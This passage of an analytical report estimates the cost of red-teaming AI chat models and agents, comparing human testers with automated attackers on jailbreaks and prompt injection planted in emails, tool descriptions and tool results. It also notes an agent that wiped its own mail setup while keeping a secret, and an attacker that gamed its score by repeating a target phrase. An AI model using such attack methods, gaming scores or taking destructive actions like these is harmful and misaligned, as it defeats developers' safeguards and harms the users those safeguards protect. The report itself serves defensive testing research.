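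The calculation also assumes that successes are independent draws from an unchanging mix of types, and that each continues to take two hours. This holds only if the agent and the testers' methods stay the same, but good testers adapt. A tester who finds a template that works everywhere may use it fifty times to collect prizes. The share of types seen once then falls, and the estimated time to the next new finding rises, even though the same tester might find something new quickly by trying a different approach.

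The opposite error occurs if testers have to move on after each success. Nearly every type then appears only once, so the estimate approaches 100% and the predicted time to find the next new type approaches two hours, even if each new type is taking longer to find than the last. Testers working under that rule should record the hours between new types instead.

Fixing weaknesses during a campaign also changes the calculation. If the developer repairs all 30 known types and the repairs have no other effect, every success is new, but testers succeed once every 25 hours instead of every two. The next new finding takes as much testing as before, although testers no longer spend time reading and reporting repeats. Such repairs may partly explain the longer times to a universal jailbreak that UK AISI has recorded.

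### What the fuzzing of ordinary software suggests

Fuzzing tests software automatically by generating huge numbers of inputs and checking for crashes. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) uses data from nearly 300 open-source programs and more than four years of processor time. Doubling the number of machines halved the time a fuzzer took to find the same flaws, but finding more flaws in the same time required exponentially more machines, perhaps twice as many for each new flaw.

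If a red team's total budget also had to double for each new finding, starting at $100 for the first, ten findings would cost $51,200, and half of that would go on the tenth.

Böhme and Falk illustrate the result with a hypothetical case. Google has stopped finding flaws with 25,000 machines, so it uses 2.5 million for a month and finds five more. By their rule, an attacker would then need 250 million machines to find at most another five in a month. Their actual experiments were far smaller. To simulate more machines, they divided the times recorded in ordinary runs, which assumes that machines can share their work without overhead. The real cost of a new flaw would therefore be higher.

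Repeats are also very common in fuzzing. The blog Shape of Code (2023) describes an experiment in which eight fuzzers ran more than 15,000 times in total on the program JasPer and found 77 distinct coding mistakes. The researchers left the mistakes in place, so the fuzzers kept finding them. Many fuzzers stop when the program crashes, so a known mistake can end a run that might have found a new one. A familiar trick can waste an agent trial in the same way if the agent falls for it at the third step and never reaches the later ones.

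The comparison with manual red-teaming has an important flaw, because Böhme and Falk studied the same fuzzer running on more machines. Human testers change their methods, as the Arena's participants did when they discovered new templates, and each new tester brings different habits and knowledge.

The fuzzing result therefore applies better to a team that keeps testing the same way than to one that keeps changing its approach. If the next finding looks too expensive, bringing in different testers or building new scenarios is probably better than buying more hours of the same work.

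### What automated attackers have produced

Automated attackers can make far more attempts than people can. The fastest example here comes from Dreadnode, which supplies red-teaming software. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a system that takes instructions in plain English, then selects and runs the attacks itself. In about three hours, it made 7,727 attempts across 674 attacks on the chat model Llama 4 Scout.

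The paper's 85% success rate counts all 573 "findings", whatever their severity. Only 401 attacks (59.5%) were full jailbreaks and 20 were partial ones, so at least 152 of the findings must have been refusals. The system achieved about 134 full jailbreaks an hour, but the attacks had only 68 goals between them, so it broke at most 23 new goals an hour. Even these rates would be impressive for a human tester, but the target was poorly defended. The success rate was still 80% when requests weren't disguised. The paper has no comparison with expert testers, so its claim to have cut weeks of work to hours isn't based on a controlled test.

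*Agent Hacks Agents* comes closer to counting distinct findings on working agents. Its automated attacker must explain why an attack should work before trying it. It records a weakness only after at least three tests confirm the explanation, and if exactly three do, no more than one test may contradict it. The targets were two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each run with three models.

The attacker recorded 117 weaknesses in eight families over 1,228 attempts, or about 10 attempts per weakness and 150 per family. Each attack was limited to ten minutes, so the attacks took at most 1.75 hours of running time per weakness. A person who needed the same number of trials, at 25 minutes of attention each, would spend about 4.4 hours, or $262, per weakness. Repairs aimed at the conditions behind these weaknesses lowered the attack success rate on one benchmark by 41 percentage points, which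 suggests the attacker had identified at least some real causes.

The attacking agent that Chen and colleagues built for DTap chooses both what to write and where to plant it, such as in an email, a tool description or a file of instructions for the target agent. Its attacks succeeded at least 25% of the time against Claude Code, the most robust agent tested, and up to about 60% of the time against the weakest. But these were finished attacks that had passed human review, so the rates don't show how many attempts the attacking agent needed to produce them.

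OpenAI reports the largest search, which used more than 700,000 hours of computing (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. At $1 an hour, the search would have cost more than $700,000, which would pay for about 11,700 hours of a tester's time at $60 an hour, or more than five years of full-time work. With the best jailbreak, GPT-5.6 completed 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with its safeguards on, and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them. OpenAI doesn't say how many jailbreaks the search found, so the cost of each is unknown.

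| Automated attacker | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dheekonda and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout, a chat model | 674 attacks in about 3 hours | 401 full jailbreaks, at most 68 broken goals |
| *Agent Hacks Agents* | Two coding agents, three models each | 1,228 attempts | 117 weaknesses in eight families |
| Chen and colleagues | Agents in simulated services | 16,000 expert hours and $120,000 in computing, including the environments | 3,876 attack tasks |
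| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 and its safeguards | Over 700,000 chip hours | Number of jailbreaks not published |

### People and automated attackers on the same targets

Two studies compare people and automation directly, with opposite results. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, Dreadnode's public practice site. Most of the site's 30 challenges concern language models in chat applications. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges they attacked with any automation and 47.6% of those they attacked only by hand.

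These rates count each user's work on each challenge as one case, however many attempts it took. Per attempt, the overall success rate was 2%. The automated group's 347 cases include 187 in which users combined manual and automated methods. Users who relied entirely on automation solved 76.9% of their challenges, and those who combined the two methods solved 63.1%. Mulla and colleagues still recommend a combination, with people finding promising ideas and software trying the variations. That may be good advice despite the lower success rate, because users may have turned to a second method when a challenge was hard.

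Part of the advantage may come from persistence rather than automation. The study had to infer which sessions used automation, and its first step labelled any session with ten or fewer requests as manual. Someone who lost interest after three messages would therefore normally count as a manual failure. People who write attack software may also be more skilled or more determined than the average user.

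When people did succeed by hand, they took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automation. But people have little reason to automate a problem they can solve in two minutes, so the manual successes probably include more of the easy challenges.

The number of attempts is also uncertain. Mulla and colleagues report averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8 per manual session. But at that rate, 868 automated sessions would make about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the study's total. If the manual average is correct, automated sessions averaged only about 72 attempts. Estimates of computing costs based on the study could therefore be off by a factor of more than six.

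One challenge partly resembled an agent test because the chatbot could query a database with a hidden table. One automated session retrieved the secret on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up. Half of the users who tried automation solved this challenge, and none of those who worked entirely by hand did, but there were only about four people in the second group.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides a better comparison for agents. It tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For some of these defences, more than 500 people competed to hijack agents with text planted in tool results. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked. An automated attacker used a language model to rewrite its most promising attacks, with up to 800 tries per scenario.

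People and an automated search both attacked 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 20 of them (69%). This is the clearest evidence that people can find attacks that an automated search misses.

However, the comparison is between a crowd and a single run of the software. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, and the crowd was counted as successful if any one of them succeeded. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the software, and the other two did worse than the software. The crowd's advantage therefore came mostly from its size and variety. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would also have helped the software considerably, since its results varied a lot from run to run. Letting each search run longer would probably have helped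 less, because most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 tries.

The costs are hard to compare too. The contest had $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges, or $500 each. A search that used all 800 tries would cost less than $500 if each try cost under 62.5 cents, including the cost of running the model that wrote the attacks. But the prizes pay for only part of the participants' time, and the cost per try leaves out the researchers' work on the search software.

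The contest also took place in 2025, and the models that write automated attacks have become much more capable since then. The human lead over a single automated search may have shrunk or disappeared.

More recent evidence is mixed. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, including some that OpenAI's automated search had missed, but UK AISI may have used automation as well. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's largely automated searches found new jailbreaks, while the outside organisations reported none that qualified. Neither case is a fair comparison, because the two sides had different access and it is unknown how much effort each made.

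### The work that automation leaves to people

Automated attackers still need someone to provide environments that reset without human help. The attacker in *Agent Hacks Agents* needed only about 10 attempts per weakness, but it used tasks and success checks from three existing benchmarks. The expert labour behind one of them, DTap, would cost $960,000 at $60 an hour, eight times what Chen and colleagues spent on computing. A developer with an unusual product can't reuse all of this work.

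People also have to choose the goals. An automated search optimizes for whatever its score measures, so it usually won't look for a kind of harm that nobody thought to include. In *Agents of Chaos*, one agent wiped its own mail setup while trying to keep a secret. A search scored on extracting the secret would have recorded only a failed attempt.

Automated attackers can also exploit mistakes in the scoring. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, an attacker that had to make a model produce a particular phrase learned to repeat the phrase many times in its own text. This raised its score but revealed almost nothing about the defence. The researchers checked all the attacks by hand to rule this out. They also needed human judges in the contest because the automatic checks sometimes failed.

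Judging can become the largest cost when successes are rare. In *AgenticRed*, Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026) had a language model design complete attack systems for chat models, and compared their automated judge with the majority verdict of human reviewers. The judge agreed with the reviewers 88.5% of the time. It recognised 93% of real successes but also accepted 25% of failures.

Suppose a judge with these error rates reviews 1,000 attacks, of which 3% really succeed. It will accept 28 of the 30 successes and about 243 of the failures. A person then has to read 271 results to find the 28 real successes. At four minutes each, that takes 18 hours, or about 39 minutes per real success. At 20 minutes each, it takes 90 hours. If half of the attacks succeed, about four out of five that the same judge accepts are real successes.

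Confirming a finding also takes time. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges can exaggerate a result's severity, and their software lets people correct the verdicts. Reviewing each of the 573 findings for two minutes would take 19 hours, more than six times as long as the attacks themselves. The review would cost $1,146 and still wouldn't show which findings have the same cause.

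### When an automated attack costs less

Whether automation saves money depends on the cost of each trial and on how many more trials the software needs. This example uses invented figures for a short agent task. A manual trial costs $27: $25 for 25 minutes of a tester's time and $2 for running the agent. An automated trial costs $6: $2 for running the agent, $2 for the models that write and judge the attack, and an average of $2 for human review, because a person spends 20 minutes reading one trial in every ten. Both methods use the same environment.

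At these prices, automation is cheaper per finding if it needs fewer than 4.5 times as many trials as a person. If it needs twice as many, replacing a $27 manual trial costs $12 and saves $15. If setting up the automated attacker takes 80 hours, or $4,800, it pays for itself after replacing 320 manual trials. That is a lot of trials for one product, but not for a company that tests every new version.

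Manual attacks can be cheaper than automated ones on longer tasks, because each run costs more. If the software needs twice as many trials as a person, it is cheaper only when a run costs less than $17. At $168 per run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on UK AISI's simulated network, one manual trial would cost $193 and two automated trials would cost $344. A tester who chooses attacks carefully saves computing as well as time, and the computing saved is worth more on long tasks.

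Automation has a clearer advantage in work that doesn't require new ideas, such as rerunning an attack 30 times to see how reliable it is, or trying all the known attacks on a new version of the agent. Automating this work also gives testers more time to look for new types of attack.
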